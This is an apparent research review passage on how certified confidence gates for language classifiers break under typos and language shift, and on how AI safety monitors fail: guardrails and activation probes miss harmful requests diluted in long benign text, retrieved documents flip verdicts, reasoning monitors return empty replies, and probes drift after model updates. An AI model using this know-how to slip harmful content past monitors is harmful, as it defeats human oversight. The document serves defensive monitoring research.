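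The guarantee caps the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The false positive rate (FPR) is instead the share of wrong answers that the gate accepts. If noise makes the model err twice as often and the gate accepts the same fraction of those errors, the FPR stays the same but the accepted answers contain about twice as many errors. Noise can therefore break the guarantee even if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

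### A lucky threshold and a certified one

An operator who wants 95% accuracy and as much coverage as possible might try each candidate threshold on a labelled calibration set and keep the lowest one at which at least 95% of accepted answers were correct. Brom calls this the point rule because it relies on a single estimate of accuracy, without allowing for chance.

A threshold can pass by chance even when its true accuracy is too low. Suppose the true accuracy at some threshold is 94.8%, just below the required 95%. In a sample of 1,000 accepted answers, the observed accuracy typically varies by 0.7 percentage points, so it reaches 95% about 39% of the time. Because the rule stops at the first threshold that passes, it favours thresholds whose samples happen to overstate their accuracy. It tends to choose one where the true accuracy is close to 95%, and the guarantee then holds on new data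 about half the time.

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method that allows for luck by testing each threshold statistically. If the gate accepts n calibration answers at some threshold and c of them are correct, the method calculates

p = P(Bin(n, 0.95) ≥ c),

the chance that a gate with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get at least c out of n right. The steps are:

1. Start from the highest threshold that accepts enough answers for the test to be able to pass.
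2. If p is at most 5%, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one and repeat.
3. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

The procedure tests the thresholds in a fixed order, so it can choose a bad one only if the first bad threshold it tests wrongly passes. The overall risk of choosing a bad threshold is therefore at most 5%, despite the many tests.

With 500 accepted answers, the point rule allows 25 errors, but Learn then Test allows only 16, an observed accuracy of 96.8%. Even if every accepted answer is correct, Learn then Test needs at least 59 of them to support a 95% accuracy guarantee, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 5%. A 99% guarantee needs at least 299.

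### 190 evaluations on familiar text

To measure how often each rule fails, Brom treated a set of labelled items, usually 2,000, as the whole population. Brom then drew a random calibration sample, typically 1,000 of these items, chose a threshold and calculated the accuracy of the accepted answers over the whole population. Brom repeated this 2,000 to 10,000 times for each combination of model, dataset and target accuracy, and counted a guarantee as broken when more than 5% of the draws gave a threshold with accuracy below the target, after allowing for the randomness of the draws.

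The calibration items and the population were exchangeable in 190 of these evaluations, with targets from 90% to 99%. The point rule violated the accuracy guarantee in 147 of them, while Learn then Test never did. The table gives averages.

| Model | Evaluations | Draws below target, point rule | Draws below target, Learn then Test | Decided alone per 1,000, point rule | Decided alone per 1,000, Learn then Test |
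|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya fine-tuned | 90 | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

The last two columns show the loss from certification, which is largest for the weakest model. A draw in which no threshold passes also counts as meeting the guarantee, so a rule can succeed by accepting no answers. This happened, for example, in all ten evaluations in which the models rated the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, given only the claim. The point rule often succeeded because the model was accurate enough to meet the target even if every answer was accepted, so any threshold would work.

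Brom labels this comparison exploratory, which in the study means Brom chose it after seeing data or did not register it in advance. However, independent work supports the result. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found that uncertified thresholds for signal detectors exceeded their error budget in up to 73% of trials.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that methods like Learn then Test control the error regardless of the model's quality. But they require exchangeable cases, and even a small departure from exchangeability can matter. Brom collected about 3,000 more requests in each language from other parts of MASSIVE and repeated six of the evaluations on them. Learn then Test's guarantee failed in two of the six. The fine-tuned Laya's accuracy was 96.5% on the new requests instead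 of 97.5%, and its 99% guarantee failed in 30% of draws. One possible reason is that some of the original requests closely resembled its training examples.

### Adding typing errors

MASSIVE's requests are clean and in lower case, unlike much of what people type. Brom damaged the 1,000 reporting requests in five ways:

- Keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words. Each replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, deletes a letter, doubles one or swaps two.
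- Neighbouring words in the wrong order.
- Lower case with no punctuation.
- Missing accents.
- A mixed profile that combines keyboard typos with the other three kinds.

The operators are random but repeatable. Brom chose the thresholds on clean text and applied them to the damaged requests. The table shows the results for a 95% accuracy guarantee, with mixed-profile typos in 10% of words.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed noise | Draws that broke the promise, clean | Draws that broke the promise, mixed noise |
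|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Laya fine-tuned, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya as released, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |

These thresholds come from a Bayesian rule closely related to Learn then Test. The rule calculates a lower bound on the accuracy and keeps the lowest threshold whose bound reaches 95%. Its accuracy guarantee held in 183 of the 190 evaluations on familiar text. Brom reports that Learn then Test failed similarly on noisy text.

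The accuracy guarantee failed in 11 of the 12 typo and mixed-noise conditions across both languages for the fine-tuned Laya, and in 9 of 12 for Jev. Accuracy fell gradually, as it did for most image classifiers, and swapping words or dropping punctuation had almost no effect. Accuracy on clean text was also a poor guide to which model to choose. The fine-tuned Laya was 2.3 points more accurate than Jev on clean Portuguese, but the two were level under mixed noise.

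Brom registered the noise analysis before running it but still calls it exploratory, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Jumps from 0% to 97% or 100% are too large for the missing correction to matter much. However, the noise is synthetic, and real messages also contain abbreviations, mixed languages and speech recognition errors.

### Slack

A loss of 1.3 points in accuracy broke a promise that had held in every draw because the promise had almost no room to spare. Brom calls that room slack. If θ is the accuracy among accepted answers and α is the target,

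slack = θ − α.

In English, Jev's gate accepted more than 99% of the requests, and 96.2% of the accepted answers were correct, which is 1.2 points above the guaranteed accuracy. If accuracy among accepted answers drops by more than 1.2 points, the guarantee fails, regardless of how the threshold was chosen.

With so little slack, a few answers can decide whether the guarantee holds. Under mixed noise, Jev got 52 of the 1,000 English requests wrong. Suppose the gate passes six requests to a person and accepts 994. The guarantee allows errors on 5% of accepted requests, which is 49.7 here, so it holds if at least three of the six were errors and fails if only two were. Small differences in the threshold between draws can therefore change the result, which probably explains why the guarantee failed in 75% of draws and held in 25%. The failure was clearer for the fine-tuned Laya. Its gate accepted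 nearly everything, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 97.3% to 93.9%, when it had only about 2.3 points of slack.

Jev's accuracy guarantee held up better in Portuguese than in English, although its Portuguese accuracy was lower throughout. This is probably because its Portuguese accuracy on clean text was so close to 95% that it needed a stricter threshold. The Portuguese gate sent about 25 requests per 1,000 to a person, compared with 6 in English, and the stricter threshold also caught some of the errors caused by noise.

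The accuracy margin that Learn then Test requires allows for chance variation in the calibration sample, not for noisy inputs, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With 500 accepted answers, the observed accuracy has to be 96.8%, but with 10,000 about 95.4% is enough. An operator who collects more clean examples in order to accept as many cases as possible can therefore end up with a gate that fails at a lower level of noise.

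An operator could leave a margin for error by setting the threshold for 99% accuracy while promising 95%. With Learn then Test, this would cut the number of texts that Jev decides alone from 974 to 338 per 1,000 in Portuguese and from 994 to 447 in English.

The guarantee can fail even when the loss in accuracy is too small to measure. When Jev sorted news headlines into categories, typos lowered its accuracy by half a point, with a margin of error that included no change. Its 95% guarantee still failed in 20% of draws.

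### One English threshold in 51 other language versions

Brom applied the same test to language, choosing Jev's threshold on English requests and using it on the same requests in MASSIVE's 51 other versions. The 95% guarantee held in 8 of them, and slack predicted which ones. The guarantee held in every version where Jev lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy compared with English, and failed in every version where it lost 1.2 or more. The table shows a few of the versions.

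| Language version | Jev's accuracy | Loss against English | Draws that broke the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 95.8% | 0.3 points | 0% |
| Portuguese | 95.0% | 1.1 points | 0% |
| Spanish | 94.9% | 1.2 points | 31% |
| Polish | 94.9% | 1.2 points | 77% |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 4.4 points | 98% |
| Javanese | 86.7% | 9.4 points | 100% |

Portuguese and Spanish differ by one correct answer in 1,000, so the list of eight would probably change with another sample of requests. The steep rise in failures once the loss reaches the slack is better supported, because it appears across all 51 versions. Brom also registered this analysis in advance and again classes it as exploratory.

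In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a gate with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 rarely accepted wrong answers in any language, which appears to conflict with Brom's result. However, the gate accepted fewer answers in every language other than English. Among requests that the model answered correctly both in English and in another language, it accepted the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. The two results are compatible if 0.9 is a much stricter threshold than Brom's, which let through more than 99% of the English requests. When the model makes more errors, a strict gate passes more cases to people, which the operator can count without labels, while a lenient gate accepts the additional errors.

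### Why confidence gave little warning

Typing noise hardly changed the number of cases sent to people, although a sudden rise in that number would be the simplest way to spot a failing gate without labels. Brom trained Laya three times on 8,000 Portuguese requests. Under mixed noise, the accuracy guarantee failed in 97% to 100% of draws for all three models. The gates let the models decide 994, 997 and 996 of every 1,000 clean requests alone, and 983, 992 and 996 of every 1,000 noisy ones. For the third model, the number of cases sent to people didn't change, and the guarantee failed in every draw.

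Measuring calibration did not reveal the failures either. In the language tests, Brom grouped Jev's answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The typical gap was between 0.9 and 3.0 points in every version, against 1.6 in English, yet the guarantee failed in 43 of them. The threshold sets only the lowest confidence that the gate accepts, whereas the guarantee covers the average accuracy of all accepted answers. If noise or a new language moves many answers from a confidence of 0.99 to 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the gate still accepts all of them, and their average accuracy falls even though every probability may be well calibrated.

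A better label-free check would track the average confidence of the accepted answers. But a calibration gap of up to 3 points is larger than a slack of 1.2, so the check could miss a broken guarantee or raise a false alarm. It would work better for a gate with more slack. Calibration can also be much worse on another task. Jev's gap was 2.0 points on the Portuguese requests but 17.1 on tweets about finance. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) concludes that a calibration score on one dataset and format cannot certify a policy for controlling risk in use.

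High confidence in a single answer is an even weaker sign that the answer would stay the same after a typo. Brom wrote a program that searched for the most damaging typos in 200 requests per language, so the results reflect deliberate manipulation rather than random noise. One typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of the Portuguese requests, and three changed 77.5%. Before the typos, the median confidence of the decisions that changed was 0.9999. Afterwards, the model's confidence varied. Misspelling "temperature" as "temprature" turned the weather query into a request for music with a confidence of 0.33, which a moderately strict gate would send to a person. In a Portuguese example, a single wrong letter led to a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.92. Brom did not run this attack on Jev.

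On average, confidence helps tell correct answers from wrong ones. On the clean requests, its AUROC for this was between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the model and language, and about 0.9 for Jev. The AUROC also depends on the task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested Jev on judging the quality of other systems' answers and measured 0.839 and 0.740 on two yes-or-no tasks and 0.682 on choosing the better of two answers.

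### Training on noisy text

Brom also trained Laya with noise, passing half of the training requests through a randomly chosen noise operator and changing nothing else. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy on Portuguese requests with mixed noise rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text. This recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise, needed no additional labels and did not meaningfully lower accuracy on clean text. In English the gain was 0.8 points.

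An accuracy of 94.6% is still below the guaranteed 95%, so a gate that accepts nearly every answer would continue to miss its guarantee. Training with noise improves the model but doesn't change the threshold, which was set on clean examples.

Developers also have to guess which noise to add. In another of Brom's tests, the fine-tuned Laya had to tell real Portuguese news articles from fake ones. Typos lowered its score by only half a point, but removing punctuation lowered it by 34.3 points. The fake articles in the training data contained more quotation marks and exclamation marks, and the model relied on them. Testing on held-out articles from the same data would not have revealed this, because they would have had the same punctuation.

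### Calibrating on realistic traffic

The main remedy is to choose the threshold on labelled examples that resemble what the gate will receive, including typing errors. This makes the calibration examples and later cases exchangeable again, so the certificate applies. Importance weighting of old examples could in principle correct for the shift, but *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power-grid safety checks, points out that this requires knowing how much more likely each case is now than before, which is usually unknown. Its method instead calibrates on a fresh sample from current operation.

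Brom's language tests give a rough idea of how much local calibration helps. With a threshold chosen on English, the released Laya met the 95% accuracy target in 1 of the 51 language versions. When Learn then Test chose a threshold for each language, it met the target in 35. For the fine-tuned Laya, the count rose from 6 to 20. However, the typical local threshold let the released Laya decide only 45 of every 1,000 requests alone, and many versions still missed the target. Brom judged each version on a single set of 1,000 requests, so the counts partly reflect chance differences between the calibration and reporting sets.

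When noise comes and goes, the operator has to keep recalibrating. In an exploratory simulation, Brom sent a stream of 9,000 Portuguese requests through the gate while the share with heavy typing noise rose and fell every 2,000 requests. People labelled every request that the gate passed to them, plus a random 5% of those it accepted. Retraining the model every 3,000 requests left accuracy below 95% in 44% of the windows of 500 requests. Choosing a new threshold with Learn then Test in every window, without retraining, reduced that to 0.7%. This required people to label 334 of every 1,000 requests.

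## Language-model safety monitors on long inputs

A monitor may miss harmful text in a long prompt even when typing errors have not damaged it, because nearly everything around it is harmless. Guardrails screen a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Developers train and test most of them on short texts, but a prompt may now contain a whole codebase.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short passages with known labels inside neutral Wikipedia text and ran 15 guardrails on the result. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average true positive rate (TPR) fell by 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's TPR fell from 66% to 15%, while that of the most robust guardrail, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, fell from 84% to 69%. The guardrails passed harmless inputs about as often as before, so a count of false alarms would not have warned an operator of the decline.

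Monitors may do worse on longer inputs because of the length itself or because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Chen and colleagues separated these effects by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole input. As inputs grew longer, the true-positive rate (TPR) fell from 85% to 68% with this repetition, compared with 76% to 25% with harmless filler. About a third of the loss therefore comes from length and the rest from dilution. In another test on six guardrails, deleting everything except the harmful passage raised the TPR from 48% to 70%. Filler from real chats, source code and Chinese Wikipedia lowered the TPR by 33 to 41 percentage points.

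Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found the same decline in shorter inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked three small general-purpose models to pick out the harmful sentences from a numbered list. The models balanced misses and false alarms best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and they found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the list.

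### What a probe reads

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the same prompt. Recognising these requests is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

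The training set held 3,175 prompts, none of them long. Of these, 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were ordinary harmless requests and 41 were conversations that turned harmful over several turns. The researchers also used short prompts to choose the thresholds, minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss.

The researchers avoided training on long examples because the activations from a full training set would not fit in the chips' memory. A single million-token prompt produces a million lists of activations. When they did train one probe on long prompts, the cost rose 22-fold.

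### How a probe combines its token scores

A probe scores every token and has to reduce those scores to one number. Write s for a token's score and n for the number of tokens. The main methods are:

- Mean: add up the scores and divide by n.
- Attention: take a weighted average, Σ w·s / Σ w, where the probe learns which kinds of token deserve a large weight w.
- Maximum: take the highest score. The version in the study, called MultiMax, does this for several sets of scores, or heads, and adds up the results.
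- Rolling windows: take the weighted average of every run of ten neighbouring tokens, then the highest of these averages.

Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 4, while harmless tokens score 0 on average. The mean score is 2.0 for a 100-token input but 0.02 for a 10,000-token input, far below any threshold that suits short inputs.

Attention delays the problem until inputs are longer. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens account for 99% of the total weight in the short input, a third in the 10,000-token input and about 0.6% at 900,000 tokens. The table shows the resulting scores and, for the two methods based on a maximum, the typical score of a completely harmless input whose token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

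| Tokens in the input | Mean, harmful input | Attention, harmful input | Highest single token, harmless input | Highest ten-token average, harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 900,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Lowering the threshold for long inputs would only partly restore the mean's performance. The mean's random scatter also shrinks, to 1/√n, so d' is 200/√n, which is 20 at 100 tokens, 2 at 10,000 and 0.2 at 900,000. With the FPR held at 1%, averaging over the harmless text reduces the TPR to 37% at 10,000 tokens and below 2% at 900,000.

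Taking the maximum token score does not dilute the harmful tokens, but the highest harmless score rises with length. At 900,000 tokens, it typically exceeds the average harmful token's score. Ten-token averages vary less, so a threshold of 2 would separate harmful from harmless inputs at every length in the table. Real scores are harder to separate because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and a harmless manual on network security may contain whole passages that score high.

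### Repeated chances of a false alarm

A monitor that takes a maximum gives every harmless input many chances to cause a false alarm. If an input has 1,000 windows and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 9.5%,

provided the windows are independent. Windows that overlap share tokens and tend to cross together, which lowers the figure. With 90,000 independent windows, nearly every harmless input would trigger an alarm. The radar receiver that tests 100,000 empty cells per sweep faces the same arithmetic, but there a false alarm costs one false target, whereas here it can block the user's whole request.

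The arithmetic also applies to the simplest remedy for dilution, which is to cut the input into pieces and flag the whole input if the guardrail flags any piece. Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64 to 512 words, choosing the size by input length. At 32,768 words, the average F1-score of six guardrails rose from 40 to 79. But an input of that length contains 64 pieces of 512 words, and a guardrail with an FPR of 1% per piece would flag 47% of harmless inputs. The test probably understates how many false alarms this method causes, because the researchers had removed from the filler every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guardrails flagged.

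Monitors can do much worse on unscreened text. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed LLaMA-3 online comments one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 30% of the non-toxic ones. At that rate, a rule that flags a thread if any comment looks toxic would flag about 97% of harmless ten-comment threads. Splitting up the text also hides any harm that is clear only when the pieces are read together.

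### Measured error rates

Kramár and colleagues built their long test prompts from public code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined an ordinary coding request with several code repositories. The harmful prompts had an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
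|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
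| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked to judge | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The mean probe failed silently. It missed 99% of the long attacks, but its false positive rate was lower on long harmless prompts than on short ones, so its logs would have looked better than before.

The moving average in the third row gives each new token half the weight and halves the weight of everything earlier. This smooths the scores only about as much as averaging three tokens, which may be why it raised so many false alarms. The likely reason MultiMax's FPR rose from 7.8% to 82% is that the highest score in every head rises with length, so the sum over 20 heads rises for every long input. Doubling the number of independent chances of a false alarm would have raised the FPR only to about 15%. MultiMax results also varied widely between training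 runs that differed only in their random starting values.

The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further work, came close to the probe trained on long prompts without the extra resources that such training takes. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, which would make its 3.0% miss rate seven misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 6%. AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, automatically searched about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at designs that take maxima.

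Fixing the length problem did not solve the problems caused by other distribution shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of the conversations that became harmful over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

A single summary figure can hide a monitor's failures on long inputs. In an earlier weighting, the researchers counted a miss one-fifth as heavily as in the final paper and chose the thresholds again. The plain attention probe then missed 92% of long attacks, yet its overall weighted error was 0.94%, better than Flash's 1.32%. With the final paper's weighting, Flash had the lower error, at 2.0% against the probe's 3.5%.

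### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade uses the probe, which takes little compute, for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It passes inputs that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

At its best setting, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the saving is more consistent with the smaller figure. They plotted the results by varying the thresholds on test data, which can make the best setting look better than it is, and the error bars of most settings overlap. The evidence for the savings is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes that draw on this work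 into the public versions of Gemini.

A cascade helps only when the probe's score is uncertain. If harmless text has pulled the score of a long attack down to the level of ordinary traffic, the system lets the attack through without sending it to Flash. Developers therefore have to fix this dilution in the probe first. The larger model also has to handle long inputs, so Flash-Lite, which missed more than half of the long attacks, would be a poor choice for the second stage.

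### One threshold for the whole sequence

Instead of working out how many chances a harmless input has, a developer can set the threshold on whole inputs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, did this for monitors that score a model's output step by step as the model writes it. They count a false alarm when any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. For a monitor that flags high scores, the procedure is:

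1. Collect n sequences that people have labelled safe.
2. Record the highest score in each sequence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no larger than the FPR allowed, where k is the number of safe sequences whose highest score reaches the threshold.

This is the same calibration-set argument, with one number per sequence instead of one per input. It holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, because the procedure never multiplies the steps' probabilities together. The same method would work for the windows of a long prompt.

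The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version holds for all but a chosen small fraction of them and requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses. Both versions assume that the labelled sequences are exchangeable with later ones, including in length. If a developer calibrates to a 1% FPR on inputs with 1,000 independent windows and users then start sending inputs with 10,000, the FPR rises to 9.6%. Operators can measure input length without labels, so they can detect this shift and calibrate each range of lengths separately.

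In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the false positive rate stayed within the allowed level. The monitor caught nearly all unsafe sequences when it used scores from a model trained to score harm token by token, but fewer than 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations turn by turn. A more elaborate method that learns a separate model for each step caught more wrong mathematical solutions but raised its alarms later than the single threshold, which raised them about halfway through.

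Schirmer and colleagues also show how to cap the miss rate by calibrating on unsafe sequences instead. For long prompts, those sequences would need the same proportion of harmful text as future attacks, and nobody knows that proportion in advance.

### Harmless documents that change the verdict

Software adds much of the harmless text in a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, each given once alone and once with five Wikipedia extracts attached.

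The extracts changed 3% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the guardrail, and 10.9% on average. In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became wrong, which for a harmful question means the guardrail missed it. Guardrails that judged a model's answers changed their verdicts in 5% to 15% of cases. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

One document caused most of the flips, and going up to ten added few. Chen and colleagues instead measured a steady decline. The patterns may differ because the retrieval prompts keep the user's question separate from the documents, while the Wikipedia filler came both before and after the harmful passage.

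Guardrails' verdicts on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous flipped about as often, in 14% of cases, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. This suggests that encyclopedic text pushes a guardrail towards "safe" whatever the question, which lowers both the TPR and the FPR. In the bell-curve example, this is a uniform fall in scores, which a lower threshold could correct. However, the size of the effect varied between guardrails and changed with the search method used to find the documents.

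An operator could measure the flip rate on live traffic without labels by running the guardrail with and without the documents. The flip rate measures instability rather than error, as does Levene and Harris's comparison of an input with a noisier copy.

Neither of two remedies eliminated the flips. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips on questions for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips made the verdict worse. Having GPT-oss-120B reason longer cut its flip rate by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

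### Scores that never arrive

A monitor can also fail by returning no verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* measured these missing verdicts alongside its work on alarms for drifting scores. A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and a limit on output tokens usually covers both. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty.

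For OpenAI's o3, asked to rate the risk of simple harmless prompts, the share of replies that contained a valid score followed a steep S-shaped curve:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.173 (T − 46))),

where T is the token limit. Half the replies were valid at 46 tokens (with a 95% interval of 41 to 51) and 90% at about 59. Ten tokens below the midpoint, the curve gives 15%. At a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. At 500 tokens, they returned 99 or 100 and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

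Testing the limit only on harmless prompts can miss failures on harmful ones. The midpoint for harmful prompts with a string of extra characters attached was 117 tokens. At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 gave a score for 13% of these prompts, while the fitted curve for harmless prompts is above 99%. The experiment used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind at each limit, and it does not show whether the harmful content or the extra length used up the tokens.

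The effect of an empty reply depends on the software that reads it. In this study, the program replaced missing scores with 1.0, the most dangerous rating, so 12 of 31 models seemed to flag every input. The author first mistook this for a side effect of how developers had trained the models. Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would instead let every harmful prompt through. Neither case would produce an error message.

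Long inputs can cause the same failure even without a tight limit. Chen and colleagues found that the guardrail WildGuard gave unreadable verdicts on 40% of inputs at 32,768 words, and they counted each of these verdicts as an error. An operator can count empty and unreadable replies without labels, and can retry those inputs or send them to a person instead of filling in a score.

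## Guardrail probes whose false-alarm rate moves when the model is updated

A probe can become unreliable even when the prompts stay the same, because it reads the activations of a language model, which developers may train further, compress or replace with a new version. After such an update, the same prompt produces different activations, so an unchanged probe gives it a different score. An operator who keeps the old threshold might wrongly believe that it still flags 1% of harmless prompts.

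A harmless prompt remains harmless when the model changes, so operators can run their old labelled prompts through the new model and compare the scores without labelling anything new. They lack this advantage with fog or typing errors.

### Fine-tuning and compression

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of the models. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, update, monitoring task, layer and training run, counting a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

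Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, caused a big drop in 1% to 3% of cases and no failures. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases and a failure in 14%. Across all updates, a big drop occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations, but the old probes no longer detected it well.

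Duan's two criteria use only AUROC, but an operator also needs to know the error rates at the threshold in use.

### Eighteen cases in two phases

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this directly. Each of their 18 cases is one public update tested on one collection of labelled prompts. The procedure was:

1. Train a probe on labelled harmful and harmless prompts, using the layer of the old model that separates them best. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens.
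2. Set the threshold at the lowest score that flags at most 1% of a calibration set of harmless prompts.
3. Replace the old model with the updated one, and keep the probe, the layer and the threshold.
4. Measure the error rates on other prompts, the same ones before and after the update.

The threshold depends on about ten of the 1,000 calibration prompts, so the researchers averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets, and over five training runs of the probe.

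Phase 1 has nine cases from seven updates, because the researchers tested two of the updates on both prompt collections. Six of the updates turn a base model, which only continues text, into an "instruct" model, which follows instructions. The seventh replaces Llama 3's base model with Llama 3.1's. Phase 2 has nine more updates, which the researchers chose by a rule they wrote down before they had any Phase 2 results. Four are new releases of instruct models, and five are successive stages in the training of two models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

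All the models are open and have at most 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim assume that an operator leaves the probe and the threshold in place when the model changes, but they do not document a real guardrail where this happened.

### More false alarms with the same AUROC

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed less than twofold in the other seven. The table shows seven of the 18 cases. Its Phase 1 cases use prompts from Aegis 2.0, and its Phase 2 cases use WildGuardMix.

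| Update | Phase | FPR multiplied by | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first training stage | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
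| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 2 | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst case, Mistral 7B on Aegis 2.0, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is slightly above 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction across the 18 cases. None of the probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

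For the chatbot with 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, the Mistral update would raise daily false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000. The monitor would also catch 79 harmful requests instead of 40. In all ten cases where the FPR doubled, the TPR also rose, so the probes had become stricter, not worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The update from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. False alarms almost disappeared, but the true-positive rate halved. An operator who looked only at false alarms would see an improvement, and the AUROC would look normal.

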